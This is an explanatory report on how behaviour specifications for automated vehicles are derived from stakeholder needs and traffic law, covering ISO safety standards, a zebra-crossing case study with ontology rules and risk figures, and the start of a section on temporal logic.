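# Requirements for the Behaviour Specification of Automated Vehicles

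## What a behaviour specification is and what is required of it

An automated vehicle has a system that performs the whole driving task under specified conditions. On the scale published by SAE International, an engineering society, such vehicles begin at Level 3. At Level 2 and below, a human driver remains responsible for driving, however much the car assists. While a Level 3 or higher system is driving, no human driver decides from moment to moment whether to give way, overtake or wait, so the developers have to settle these questions beforehand. They do so in the behaviour specification, which states which manoeuvres the vehicle may perform under which conditions. Developers write it before they choose sensors or software.

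*An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte et al., 2024) uses a zebra crossing in Germany to show why developers need a behaviour specification. A car approaches as a pedestrian is about to cross. The car should clearly stop, but people differ about when and how. A passenger could expect it to stop only if a collision is imminent, while the pedestrian could expect it to slow down early and respect the right of way. The pedestrian might also step into the road a little before the stripes. An adult who did this would probably let the car pass first, but a child may believe that they have right of way there too. The German Road Traffic Regulation gives priority to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use the crossing, but it does not define what makes an intention foreseeable.

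A human driver resolves all this quickly on the road, but for an automated vehicle, some answer has to exist before the car is deployed. If no developer writes it down, it will still be implicit in a threshold in the code or in the choice of training data, where nobody can easily examine it. Manufacturers also have legal reasons to care about how the vehicle is specified. In the European Union, type approval depends on whether the vehicle's behaviour complies with local traffic rules, and under German law, product liability depends on whether the design was defective.

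### The main terms

Salem and colleagues define a behaviour specification as a consistent set of requirements for the manoeuvre options that an automated vehicle may perform under specified conditions. Most words in that definition have a technical meaning.

A scene is a snapshot of traffic that includes the road, the signs, the people and vehicles, and the position of each. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, and developers use scenarios to state the conditions under which a behaviour applies. A manoeuvre has an intention and is an abstraction over many possible trajectories. For example, "stop" covers every braking curve that brings the car to rest before the zebra crossing. When more than one manoeuvre is open to the vehicle in a scene, each is a manoeuvre option. In the scheme that Salem and colleagues adopt, an option pairs a lengthwise manoeuvre (start, stop, follow the desired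 speed, follow the vehicle ahead) with a sideways one (keep lane, change lane, pass). At the zebra crossing, the relevant options are to keep the lane and stop, or to keep the lane and continue at the desired speed.

A stakeholder need is what a person or body affected by the vehicle expects of it, such as "respect my right of way". Needs are often vague, and they conflict with one another. A stakeholder requirement is a need that engineers have rewritten in clear, checkable terms and reconciled with other needs. For example, a requirement might state that the vehicle shall stop before the marked area whenever a pedestrian stands within a stated distance of that area.

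Salem and colleagues also distinguish norm behaviour from target behaviour. Norm behaviour is what law, society and ethics expect across scenarios, before anyone has resolved the conflicts between those expectations. Target behaviour is the reconciled behaviour required in one particular scenario. A German-language forerunner, Salem, Haber and colleagues (2022), *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge*, gives an example. The norm is that vehicles do not cross a solid lane marking. If something blocks the vehicle's own lane and the next lane is free, developers could still decide that crossing the line is right, and cite the German legal provision on necessity as their justification. A court or an ethics council may later disagree, so it matters a good deal whether the developers recorded their reasons.

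The target operational domain is the set of real conditions in which people expect the vehicle to operate. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which engineers designed a given system to function. If a shuttle service is planned for a town with foggy winters, fog is part of the target operational domain, but whether it is part of the ODD depends on the sensors engineers fit. Salem and colleagues write the specification for the target operational domain because defining an ODD requires details of a system that does not yet exist.

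"Behaviour" has two meanings in this literature. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) uses it only for what an outside observer can measure, which is the movements of the car and of everyone around it. Salem and colleagues also include internal behaviour, the flow of information from a stimulus in the environment to the vehicle's response. Suppose a car stops before a pedestrian crossing because its sensor data shows an obstacle that isn't there, while a pedestrian it never detected is waiting to cross. The outcome complies under the narrower meaning, but the wider meaning also covers the detection errors, which a safety engineer would want to know about.

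### How it differs from a planner and from a test catalogue

A motion planner is software that runs in the moving car and computes the trajectory to follow. A behaviour specification is a document written during design that limits which trajectories the planner may produce but leaves open how it computes them. Censi and colleagues treat the planner as a black box. They quote the maxim "good specifications specify little" because engineers should keep their freedom where nobody has a preference about what the car does.

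A behaviour specification and a planner also differ in how they deal with uncertainty. A planner has only estimates of where a pedestrian is and what she will do next, whereas the people writing a specification can stipulate that she intends to cross and state what should follow. Salem and colleagues argue that developers should first decide what is right under known conditions, and can then derive a requirement to handle uncertainty while driving from the specification. That seems sensible as a starting point, but it leaves a lot to the later steps. In towns, it is common for a pedestrian near the kerb to be someone who may or may not be about to cross. If a specification covers only known intentions, whoever tunes the planner still has to decide what the vehicle should do in such cases.

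Engineers try out the vehicle in a collection of scenarios called a test catalogue, and they need the specification to know which outcomes count as a pass. Safety analysts need it too. In their 2022 paper, Salem and colleagues describe two existing methods of hazard identification, by Graubohm and colleagues and by Kramer and colleagues, that start from the intended behaviour and look for ways the vehicle might deviate from it. Kramer and colleagues take the intended behaviour as given. A specification can also shorten the test catalogue. Scenario-generating software produces far more scenarios than anyone can test, and developers can remove those in which their own vehicle would be performing a forbidden manoeuvre. This assumes that the finished vehicle keeps to its specification, which other tests have to establish.

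### The gap in the safety standards

Carmakers have long worked to ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety, which deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. It rests on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe. But a car with flawless hardware and software can still hit a pedestrian if its developers never specified what to do about people who cross just outside a marked crossing. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this sort. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from behaviour that developers specified badly or that the system performs poorly. ISO's example causes include unexpected behaviour due to "divergent human expectations". A passenger and a pedestrian, for instance, may expect different things of the same car.

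The most important defect here is the specification insufficiency, a gap or error in what developers specified that can lead to hazardous behaviour. Two examples in ISO's draft for comment, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), are a driving function that does not keep a safe distance to the vehicle in front and a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because nobody specified them. Such an insufficiency causes harm only in combination with a triggering condition, such as the vehicle encountering an uncommon sign.

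Developers who follow ISO 21448 therefore have to search their vehicle-level specification for insufficiencies. Salem and colleagues' objection that the standard contains no guidance on how to specify the behaviour is slightly too strong. The contents list of the 2021 draft includes an annex section of about ten pages called "Guidance for driving policy specification", where driving policy means the strategy and rules that define acceptable control actions for the vehicle. Salem and colleagues themselves cite that section for one of their requirements. However, ISO labels the whole annex informative, so it is not binding. The gap is better described as the lack of a required method for deriving what the vehicle should do from what people expect.

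The 2021 draft also excludes compliance with driving laws from its scope, except where breaking a rule could create a safety hazard. A car that regularly drives through ahead of waiting pedestrians is therefore a SOTIF issue only if this behaviour could hurt someone.

Nolte and Maurer (2025), in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, compared the documents that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 call for with the processes in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the general standard for systems engineering, which includes a process for defining stakeholder needs and requirements. They found that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention stakeholder needs. Yet developers who follow it must define criteria for acceptable risk, and Nolte and Maurer argue that nobody can do this properly without asking what the people exposed to the risk need. They attribute the omission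 to the car industry's past, when the main stakeholder was the customer, whom carmakers know well, and the driver always remained in control. By contrast, a Level 4 vehicle, which needs no human to take over within its operating conditions, affects the general public. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO 21448 for being vague about how to carry out a later design step, in which developers break a vehicle-level risk criterion down into performance targets for components.

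The critics contradict each other on whether ISO 21448 requires traceability, the ability to follow each specified behaviour back to the need and the assumptions behind it. Salem and colleagues write that the standard explicitly requires it, while Nolte and Maurer write that the standard treats it as "desirable" and sets no specific requirements for it. The discrepancy is odd because Nolte and Maurer co-authored both papers. It matters in practice because, if traceability is only desirable, a developer could conform to the standard without any of the documentation that Salem and colleagues recommend.

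According to Salem and colleagues, related documents do not close the gap. The technical report ISO/TR 4804 recommends designing behaviour scenario by scenario and states that developers will have to interpret some traffic rules. IEEE 2846-2022 sets out a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users move, and leaves refinement to regulators and manufacturers. ISO has begun revising its standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. A study for a working draft opened on 3 July 2026, so the 2022 edition is still the published version.

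### Nine requirements

Salem and colleagues responded to the gap with nine requirements that any behaviour specification should meet. In plain words:

1. Developers derive it explicitly from the needs of the relevant stakeholders.
2. They can adapt it when those needs shift, or when the limits of the actual system do.
3. It represents the stakeholder requirements consistently in all the scenarios considered.
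4. It refers to one consistent description of the environment in which the vehicle operates.
5. It contains only those details of a scenario that make a difference to the required behaviour.
6. It helps developers identify the capabilities the system must have.
7. It does not presuppose a particular technical solution.
8. It provides criteria for judging several manoeuvre options, so that engineers can compare them.
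9. It works at several levels of abstraction, from a verbal sketch of a scenario down to exact parameters.

The nine requirements do not include completeness of the specification or correctness of the behaviour it describes. Salem and colleagues do not think completeness can be proven, because a vehicle on public roads will meet conditions that nobody listed.

The argument depends mostly on the first four requirements. For each one, Salem and colleagues had a reason and built on some earlier work.

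**Stakeholder needs.** Censi and colleagues observed that defining what a self-driving car should do is itself hard, because the definition must draw on the rules of the road, the limits of the implementation, ethics, the wish that the car should appear natural to others, and local driving culture, such as the "Massachusetts left". Salem and colleagues add that these sources reflect people with different views of what counts as compliant behaviour, so a specification should start from their needs and show that it did. This leaves open which stakeholders are relevant. Their worked example draws only on one section of the German traffic regulation and its administrative guideline. They concede that a purely regulatory analysis omits some relevant needs, but still count the requirement as satisfied. As they apply it, then, a method can meet the requirement by having a place for stakeholder needs,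 even if some of those needs are missing.

**Adaptability.** A specification has to accommodate changes in both needs and requirements during development. Salem and colleagues (2022) note that court rulings and accident investigations could also force a revision during the life of the product. Technical limits can also require changes, as in Censi and colleagues' example of a car that has to drive more slowly because it lacks the computing power to process what its sensors pick up. At the zebra crossing, a car that can detect a pedestrian only from 25 metres away must approach slowly enough to stop within that distance, which cannot be derived from the pedestrian's needs alone.

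This is in tension with requirement 7, since a specification that mentions a sensor range of 25 metres presupposes a technical solution. Salem and colleagues suggest first specifying the behaviour without reference to the technology, then refining it to account for the limits of the real system. They did not try this in their case study, which they say assessed neither a shift in needs nor a limit of the implementation.

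**Consistency across scenarios.** Needs conflict and require interpretation, so requirements drawn from them can contradict one another. A specification that requires the car both to stop and to keep its speed in the same scene cannot be implemented. Salem and colleagues credit Butz, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020) with formulating this requirement earlier, in *SOCA*. The method in *SOCA* begins with a Zwicky box, a table that lists the features of a situation and the values each can take. Every combination of values is a possible case. The analyst then groups cases that call for the same behaviour into equivalence classes. *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a simple example from ISO 34502, a standard on test scenarios, in which every arrangement of traffic around a car about to merge is either "passable" or "not passable". Since each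 case falls into exactly one class, no case can carry two contradictory instructions.

Consistency alone does not make a specification adequate. A specification under which the car never stops for pedestrians would be consistent. Salem and colleagues say that a formal check can show that a specification has no contradictions, but that experts must still judge whether the behaviour satisfies the stakeholders. Their claim also covers only the scenarios considered, and nobody has yet shown how to prove that a catalogue of scenarios is good enough.

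A behaviour specification needs a single description of the environment, because requirements apply under conditions, and if those conditions are described inconsistently, the requirements will be inconsistent too. Under the German guideline, a pedestrian crossing must have stripes on the road, and a blue sign additionally indicates one. Suppose one requirement applies wherever there are stripes and another wherever there is a blue sign. Both apply at a crossing that has stripes and a sign, but if someone knocks the sign over, only the first requirement still applies, even though the vehicle is still at a crossing.

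Salem and colleagues found two models for a common description. Glatzki and colleagues divide the road network into segments where the rules for behaviour stay the same, and Butz and colleagues represent the road layout as a graph of zones. Glatzki (2023), in *Methodology for Specifying and Testing Traffic Rule Compliance for Automated Driving*, attaches five kinds of attribute to the road: speed limit, boundary, reservation (who has a claim to the space), overtaking and lighting. Salem and colleagues note that this approach leaves out the behaviour of other road users. This omission led them to requirement 5, which allows anything in a scenario that affects the required behaviour and nothing else.

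### Where the requirements come from, and the rival views

Salem and colleagues derived the nine requirements from a review of standards and research papers. They report no interviews with passengers, pedestrians, regulators or the engineers who would have to use such a specification, although they thank three colleagues from the vehicle industry for discussions. The list was therefore not explicitly derived from stakeholder needs, even though its first requirement is that a specification should be. They say the list is not exhaustive because they concentrated on traceability, and they then used it to assess their own method, which is based on an ontology (a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations that a computer can reason over). Most of the requirements have a sensible reason behind them, and several have more than one source, but they are best read as a careful proposal from one research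 group and its partners, with little testing so far.

Other researchers and developers take different approaches. Some translate traffic law directly into formal logic so that a computer can check whether a vehicle obeys it. Censi and colleagues rank rules by priority in a "rulebook" and prefer the outcome that least violates the most important rules. Others would replace a full specification with a safety benchmark, such as the performance of a careful human driver or a minimal set of rules for avoiding collisions. Some developers would have the system learn from recorded driving, so that the data define most of the desired behaviour and written requirements define hardly any.

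## Deriving behaviour from stakeholder needs

In a series of papers, Salem, Nolte, Maurer and their colleagues at TU Braunschweig argue that developers should derive a vehicle's behaviour from the needs of the people it affects. They reason that no neutral source defines correct driving, so whoever specifies it has to make assumptions and trade-offs. Other people can challenge those choices only if they are written down, so developers should record how they got from each party's needs to what the car does.

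### Why start from needs

Traffic law leaves a lot open, even though it seems the obvious neutral source of requirements. Salem and colleagues point out that legislators wrote the German rules for human drivers, that each EU member state has its own rules of conduct on the road, and that a term such as "foreseeable crossing intention" is ambiguous outside a concrete situation. Leaving terms undefined serves to keep the law flexible and let it develop, but it also creates some uncertainty about what the law requires.

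A developer might instead aim for safety and expect the rest to follow. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) explains why this also leaves much undecided. Engineers usually call a system safe when its risk is low enough to tolerate, but the Cambridge Dictionary defines safety in absolute terms, as not being in danger or at risk. An engineer and a member of the public can therefore agree that automated vehicles must be safe and still disagree about whether a given vehicle is. European type-approval rules do not resolve this. UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, but they define neither "risk" nor "safety".

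Developers who have settled on a meaning of "safe" still have to weigh safety against other goals. A car that brakes for everyone on the pavement would rarely hit a pedestrian, but it would be of little use as transport. Nolte and colleagues define harm broadly, as the violation of anything stakeholders value, and give physical wellbeing and mobility as two values that developers have to balance. Testing the car cannot determine the right balance. According to Salem and colleagues, translating the traffic code straight into formal logic does not avoid the problem, because the translator still has to make assumptions. For instance, someone has to choose what counts as "near" a crossing, and the formula then includes that choice without explaining it.

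The claim that people can challenge only written assumptions is too strong. An injured pedestrian can sue without knowing which threshold the developers chose, and a regulator can compare crash rates without reading the specification. But a written record lets reviewers object to an assumption before the car is on the road. After an incident, it also lets engineers find the assumption that failed and look for other scenarios that rely on it. Salem and colleagues similarly note that if data from cars in service contradict a documented assumption, developers can use the data to refine the specification. The weaker claim, that a written record makes assumptions easier to challenge and correct, seems right. Somebody will make these choices anyway, so the remaining question is how much work it takes to record them.

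The argument also covers cars that rely on machine learning. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) list laws, standards, societal expectations and business goals as origins of stakeholder needs. They argue that much of the difficulty in defining safe behaviour comes from the open world the car drives in, regardless of how engineers build the car. They also note that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, assumes that developers already have system-level requirements when they begin the AI-specific safety work.

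### Three standards compared

Nolte and Maurer's comparison of standards suggests that the car industry's safety standards largely skip this step. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the general systems engineering standard, an organisation first clarifies its business mission, then defines stakeholder needs and requirements, then system requirements, then the architecture, and finally the design. For every process, the standard lists the input documents and the expected output documents.

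Work under ISO 26262, the standard on component faults, begins with an "item definition", which describes the function, its assumed behaviour on the road, its interfaces, and the laws and standards that apply to it. Nolte and Maurer count these laws and standards as stakeholder requirements, so the item definition includes stakeholder needs only if they are already written into a law or standard. The counterpart in ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, is the "specification and design". It covers use cases, scenarios, an initial operational design domain, performance targets for sensors and other components, and the system architecture.

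| Standard | First document or process | Stakeholder needs | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 | Business or mission analysis | A process of their own | Mandatory documentation for every process |
| ISO 26262 | Item definition | Only through laws and standards | From hardware and software safety requirements to the designs |
| ISO 21448 | Specification and design | No explicit mention | "Desirable", with no specific requirements |

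Nolte and Maurer object that nobody can set the risk acceptance criteria ISO 21448 requires without analysing stakeholder needs, but they state this in one sentence and don't give the reasoning. An acceptance criterion sets how much risk of which harm people should accept in exchange for some benefit, and this depends on who bears the risk and what they value. The definition of unreasonable risk in ISO 26262 also refers to valid societal moral concepts.

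A developer could also take the criterion from elsewhere. The EU regulation uses the careful human driver as a reference. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving calls for a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated driving must lead to less risk than human driving. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum et al., 2024) adopts the commission's criterion for a worked example and leaves the societal negotiation over such criteria outside its scope. An individual developer can therefore apparently satisfy ISO 21448 without consulting anyone, but a commission or a regulator has then done the weighing, and the developer cannot tell whether the result suits a particular service, such as a shuttle that mostly carries schoolchildren.

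### Norm behaviour and target behaviour

Salem and colleagues organise the derivation around norm behaviour and target behaviour, the two terms introduced earlier. They class norm behaviour (the expectations of law, society and ethics) as a subset of stakeholder needs, and target behaviour as a subset of stakeholder requirements. Both terms cover internal and external behaviour, so developers can require the car both to detect a sign and to stop.

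Conflicts between norms often have no general answer. Whether a pedestrian's right of way outweighs a passenger's wish to keep moving depends on where the pedestrian is standing and what she seems about to do. Developers therefore collect needs for the whole target operational domain without reconciling them. They reconcile them within specific scenarios, where the circumstances are fixed, and record their reasons. If a court later disagrees, they can revise their decision without changing the collected needs.

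This definition leaves it unclear where purely private wishes belong. A passenger may want the car to stop only for an imminent collision, but that need is not obviously legal, societal or ethical. The concept of norm behaviour seems to suit the pedestrian's claims better than the passenger's.

### The Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis

Salem and colleagues propose a method called the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis for deriving target behaviour from norm behaviour. Analysts begin by choosing knowledge sources, the documents that contain the norms. For a service in a German town, these could be the Road Traffic Act, the Road Traffic Regulation and ethical guidelines. Analysts also need sources that explain how to interpret the norms, such as legal commentaries. Court decisions serve both purposes because they can contain norms and show how judges interpret them. The published example doesn't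 use surveys or consultations, which other researchers use to gather needs directly from people.

The analysts then work through the sources. For legal texts, Salem and colleagues adopt the four-part form in which German lawyers write an opinion on a case:

- The premise (*Obersatz*) poses the question that the opinion will answer, without prejudging it.
- The definition sets out the relevant norms and lists the features that must be present for each norm to apply.
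- The subsumption compares those features with the case. It takes the form of a syllogism: if a norm attaches a consequence to certain features, and the case has them, the consequence follows.
- The result (*Ergebnis*) answers the opening question.

Lawyers normally phrase the premise as a yes-or-no question. Salem and colleagues use an open question so that the analysis brings out all the relevant facts and rules. The legal form is useful because it requires the analyst to state each interpretive step in a sentence, so a reader can see where the text of the law stops and the analyst's assumptions begin.

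Engineers next model the findings in two ontologies. The operational domain ontology describes what is on and around the road. It sorts objects into five layers, with the road in the first, signs and markings in the second, and road users in the fourth. It also separates qualitative descriptions from numerical values. An engineer can first record that a lane's width changes linearly and add the start and end widths later, so the same model can serve both a rough verbal description and a detailed simulation.

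The behaviour specification ontology contains the manoeuvre options, the vehicle's mission and the knowledge sources, so engineers can link a manoeuvre to the section of the law it is based on. It also contains a grid of twelve zones around the car, with three columns (the car's own path, the left and the right) and four rows (two ahead, one level with the car and one behind). Engineers place the stripes, the sign and the pedestrian in zones, and the rules refer to whatever is in them.

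This ontology also contains facts, meaning statements about the scene that bear on the required behaviour, such as "there is a valid pedestrian crossing". Salem and colleagues found that facts gave lawyers and engineers something to discuss together. Lawyers need to know whether a fact holds before they can say whether a norm applies, and engineers need the same fact to connect an object on the road with a manoeuvre.

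The engineers then add inference rules for deriving facts from which objects are in which zones, and for deriving further facts or manoeuvres from those facts. The ontologies are written in the Web Ontology Language and the rules in the Semantic Web Rule Language. A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions, can process both. It derives the permitted manoeuvres for each scene and checks that the ontologies and rules do not contradict each other.

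A specification can pass this check and still be wrong, so experts have to compare the derived manoeuvres with what the sources require. If they find an error, the team goes back to the rules, the ontologies, or the choice and reading of the sources, depending on where the error arose.

Both languages assume an open world, so a statement nobody has modelled counts as unknown, not false. Salem and colleagues think this fits the developers' situation, since developers can never foresee every condition. It also prevents the reasoner from detecting what the developers have left out.

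### The zebra crossing in full

The worked example takes place at a T-junction in a German town, where a car approaches a zebra crossing as a pedestrian is about to walk onto it. The knowledge sources are section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation and its administrative guideline.

The premise is the question of which duties section 26 places on the driver. Under the definition, drivers must give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a crossing, and must enable them to cross. The definition also includes the guideline's rule that sign 293 (the stripes on the road) marks a crossing and sign 350 (the blue sign) additionally indicates one. In the subsumption, Salem and colleagues find both signs in the scene and conclude that there is a crossing. They also find a pedestrian near it and assume from this position that the pedestrian intends to cross. The result is that the driver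 must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary.

The engineers turn this into a chain of four rules:

1. If sign 293 is in the far zone of the car's own path, then the fact "sign 293 captured" holds.
2. If the facts "sign 293 captured", "sign 350 captured" and "car near a pedestrian crossing" hold, then there is a valid pedestrian crossing.
3. If there is a valid pedestrian crossing and a pedestrian is near it, then the pedestrian intends to cross.
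4. If a pedestrian intends to cross, then the car keeps its lane and stops.

For this scene, the reasoner infers that stopping before the crossing is the only compliant option. To discuss the chain of reasoning with lawyers, Salem and colleagues drew it as a "Causal Behavior Graph", in which facts are nodes and rules are arrows. For systems engineers, they used sequence diagrams in SysML, a standard graphical modelling language. They report that both helped, though their evidence is their own experience on the project.

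Part of a legal duty can be lost when it is translated into rules. The legal analysis requires a moderate approach speed, but the only two manoeuvre options in the example are to stop and to follow the desired speed. Unless the desired speed is already moderate, the rules do not ensure a moderate approach.

The condition for a valid crossing has changed too. The guideline requires only the stripes, but rule 2 also requires the blue sign. In a 2022 version of the example, Salem and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced the conditions for a valid crossing to the presence of the two signs. If someone had knocked the blue sign over, these rules would not identify a valid crossing, so they would not require a stop. The 2024 paper includes only a subset of its rules, so another rule may cover this case. But the reasoner would not flag the extra requirement, because an overly strict rule does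 not create a contradiction.

### A pedestrian who crosses early

Scenario B is the same except that the pedestrian stands on the pavement between the car and the crossing, and steps into the road there. The pedestrian is then in a different zone, so the fact "pedestrian near pedestrian crossing" no longer holds. Rule 3 therefore derives no intention to cross, and rule 4 derives no stop. The reasoner infers that the compliant manoeuvre is to keep the lane and follow the desired speed. The car drives on and hits the pedestrian.

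The written legal analysis describes the pedestrian as near the crossing in both scenarios and correctly concludes that the car must stop in both. The engineers introduced the mistake afterwards, when they turned "near" into "in the zone next to the crossing". How the car acts when a fact is missing also matters. Under the open-world assumption, an intention that the reasoner cannot infer is unknown, but the specification lets the car continue as if the pedestrian had none.

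Salem and colleagues present this as a specification insufficiency that their documentation helped to identify. That seems partly fair, since anyone who asks why the car did not stop will arrive at rule 3 and find an explicit assumption attached to it. However, Salem and colleagues designed scenario B themselves by varying the pedestrian's position, so the example does not test whether the method would reveal a problem that nobody suspected. They also write that the flaw would have been difficult to identify with a rival method by Meyer and colleagues, but they did not apply that method to the crossing.

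They repaired the specification by removing the location from the fact, so a pedestrian's presence at some position is enough to infer a crossing intention. They consider this legally sensible because German courts have in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross outside the marked area. The car now stops in both scenarios.

The vehicle also stops for every pedestrian who stands on the pavement close to a crossing, including someone who is waiting for a friend or reading a message. In a busy street this could leave passengers stuck for a long time, and it would probably annoy the drivers behind. Salem and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest including the pedestrian's posture in the next iteration. After one revision, the engineers therefore still have to define the term that the law left undefined. The court decisions give them a reason to consider pedestrians who are not yet on the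 crossing, but no way to tell which of them intend to cross.

### How large the risk is

The example does not show whether the first specification was unacceptably dangerous or the second unnecessarily cautious. Salem and colleagues had used the same crossing in *Risk Management Core*, published earlier in 2024, to show how developers could account for risk in the derivation.

T is the set of specified target behaviours, and H is the set of hazardous behaviours. A function f assigns a level of risk to a set of behaviours. The risk built into the specification is f(T ∩ H), which comes from behaviour that is both specified and hazardous. The risk from departures from the specification is f(H \ T), which comes from hazardous behaviour that nobody specified. Developers first revise the specification until f(T ∩ H) is acceptable. They then add f(H \ T), the risk from departures such as braking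 too late, and check that the sum stays below the accepted level. Driving on in scenario B belongs to T ∩ H because it is hazardous and the developers specified it.

For the numbers, the paper imagines 1,000 automated vans that operate in Berlin for 22 hours a day, all year. Each van has three near misses a year with pedestrians at crossings, and one in every 3,000 such events is a fatal collision. That makes one death a year in about eight million operating hours, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. For human drivers, the authors use a record of one pedestrian death at a Berlin crossing in the six years from 2006 to 2011, and arrive at 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour. The imagined fleet is therefore about 270 times worse and fails the test of a positive risk balance. (The annual mileage in the calculation, printed as 8.623 million kilometres, has to be 8.623 billion for the result to follow.)

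The paper presents its fleet figures as assumptions, not as a valid estimate. The human figure is also weak because it depends on a single death. Still, the calculation shows the kind of reasoning that could justify a repair. From the excess risk, the paper derives a safety goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users at crossings, and a new requirement that the car reliably detect pedestrians' intention to cross. The car should infer this intention from the traffic context as well as the pedestrian's position. In principle, this avoids stopping for everyone on the pavement, but the requirement does not state how reliable the detection must be.

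### The authors' own assessment

Salem and colleagues assessed the method against the nine requirements listed in the previous section. They judged that it satisfies requirements 1 (explicit derivation from stakeholder needs), 3 (consistency in the scenarios considered), 4 (a consistent description of the environment), 5 (only relevant details) and 7 (no particular technical solution).

They did not assess requirement 2 (adaptability). The method does not cover requirement 6 (identifying necessary capabilities), which they leave to future work. It only partly meets requirement 8 (criteria for comparing manoeuvre options), because they made only a qualitative assessment. It also only partly meets requirement 9 (several levels of abstraction), because they tried it only on verbally described scenarios without parameters.

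This is a candid list, but the same people wrote the requirements, designed the method and assessed the result. The favourable verdicts also rest on just two scenarios, which differ only in where one pedestrian stands. A handful of rules about one crossing is easy to keep consistent, so success here is little evidence that a specification for a whole town would be consistent. The paper states that two scenarios allow only limited conclusions about whether the facts and rules generalise.

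The legal basis is similarly narrow. One section of the traffic regulation and its guideline are not enough to produce a specification that complies with the entire code, and the four-part opinion is a German convention that may not suit other legal systems. Even within Germany, legal scholars do not generally accept that the law can be formalised. Salem and colleagues therefore claim only that people can trace the behaviour to its assumptions and dispute them if the car does something wrong, not that the method guarantees legal compliance.

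The practical obstacle may be the amount of work. For each scenario, engineers currently enter every object into the ontology by hand. If they put a pedestrian in the wrong zone, the reasoner will not detect the error, so someone must also check the model by hand. The reasoner also derives every statement it can, and a developer has to sort out the redundant ones. The paper suggests generating some of the entries automatically from a scenario description language. It does not measure the effort, and according to the paper, only a real development project could show whether the method takes more or less effort than other model-based methods.

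They also describe a trade-off between traceability and generality. Tying an assumption more closely to one scenario makes it easier for developers to see when it fails, but harder to know where else it holds. A road network contains far more situations than anyone can analyse in this way, so developers would have to decide which ones warrant their own legal opinion.

### From the 2022 paper to a behavioural safety concept

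The method first appeared in the group's 2022 German-language paper. Salem and colleagues defined *Normverhalten* (norm behaviour) and *Sollverhalten* (target behaviour) there in almost the same words, as the behaviour that results from legal, societal and ethical rules and from safety mechanisms. By 2024 they had dropped the safety mechanisms from both definitions and defined target behaviour as behaviour that developers derive from norm behaviour.

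The 2022 paper also split section 26 into four rules of a slightly different kind. A person in the entry area of the crossing counts as wanting to use it, and the car then stops in a zone just before the stripes. The section protects wheelchair users as well as pedestrians, but the formal rules mention only pedestrians. The paper describes its version of the condition as simplified.

In the second scenario in that paper, a parked car hides the entry area, so the approaching vehicle cannot see whether anyone is there. The ontology and rules were built without this scenario in mind and contained no concept of a hidden area, an omission only a human reader could notice. The paper concludes that experts would still have to review every scenario, because software could find logical errors but not missing knowledge. In some ways this is a more revealing test than scenario B, where the rules drew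 the boundary of "near" in the wrong place, because here the rules had no means of expressing what was wrong.

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte and colleagues return to hidden pedestrians with a hypothetical case in which an automated vehicle passes a row of parked cars and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The case assumes two stakeholder needs: that the vehicle obeys the traffic code, and that it causes less risk than human drivers in comparable conditions. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The specification insufficiency is that nobody specified hidden areas that may contain pedestrians. They propose adding such areas to the description of the environment and requiring that the vehicle can respond to hidden road users. If the vehicle relies on machine learning, the training data must also contain labelled hidden areas,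 which is a requirement that a data engineer can act on.

*Toward a Model-Based Approach for Behavioral Safety Concepts in Automated Driving* addresses what developers should do after finding such a gap. For component faults, carmakers already write safety concepts, which set out the measures against each hazard. ISO 21448 does not describe how to produce an equivalent for badly specified behaviour. The paper proposes a "behavioral safety concept", which specifies safety measures at vehicle level and links each one to the insufficiency in the target behaviour that it addresses. It presents an example SysML model for one scenario and checks the approach against the objectives of ISO 21448.

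## Writing traffic rules in logic and ranking them by priority

Deriving behaviour scenario by scenario takes a lot of work, and every country already has a traffic code. Legislators have refined these codes over decades, everyone on the road has to follow them, and European type approval depends on compliance with them. Some researchers therefore treat the code as the public's settled demand and argue that developers should focus on translating it into logic, so that a computer can check whether a vehicle obeys it. Others also start from written rules but expect them to conflict in everyday traffic, so they rank them by priority in a rulebook.

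### How temporal logic works

Ordinary logic takes statements that are true or false, such as "a pedestrian is on the crossing", and joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→). This is enough to describe one scene, but most traffic rules concern the order in which things happen. Linear temporal logic therefore treats a drive as a sequence of moments and adds four operators:

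- □p ("always"): p is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later moment.
- ○p ("next"): p is true at the next moment.
- p U q ("until"): q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

A rule for waiting at a zebra crossing could look like this:

□((car at crossing ∧ pedestrian on crossing) → (car stationary U crossing clear))

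In words, whenever the car is at the crossing and a pedestrian is on it, the car remains stationary until the crossing is clear.

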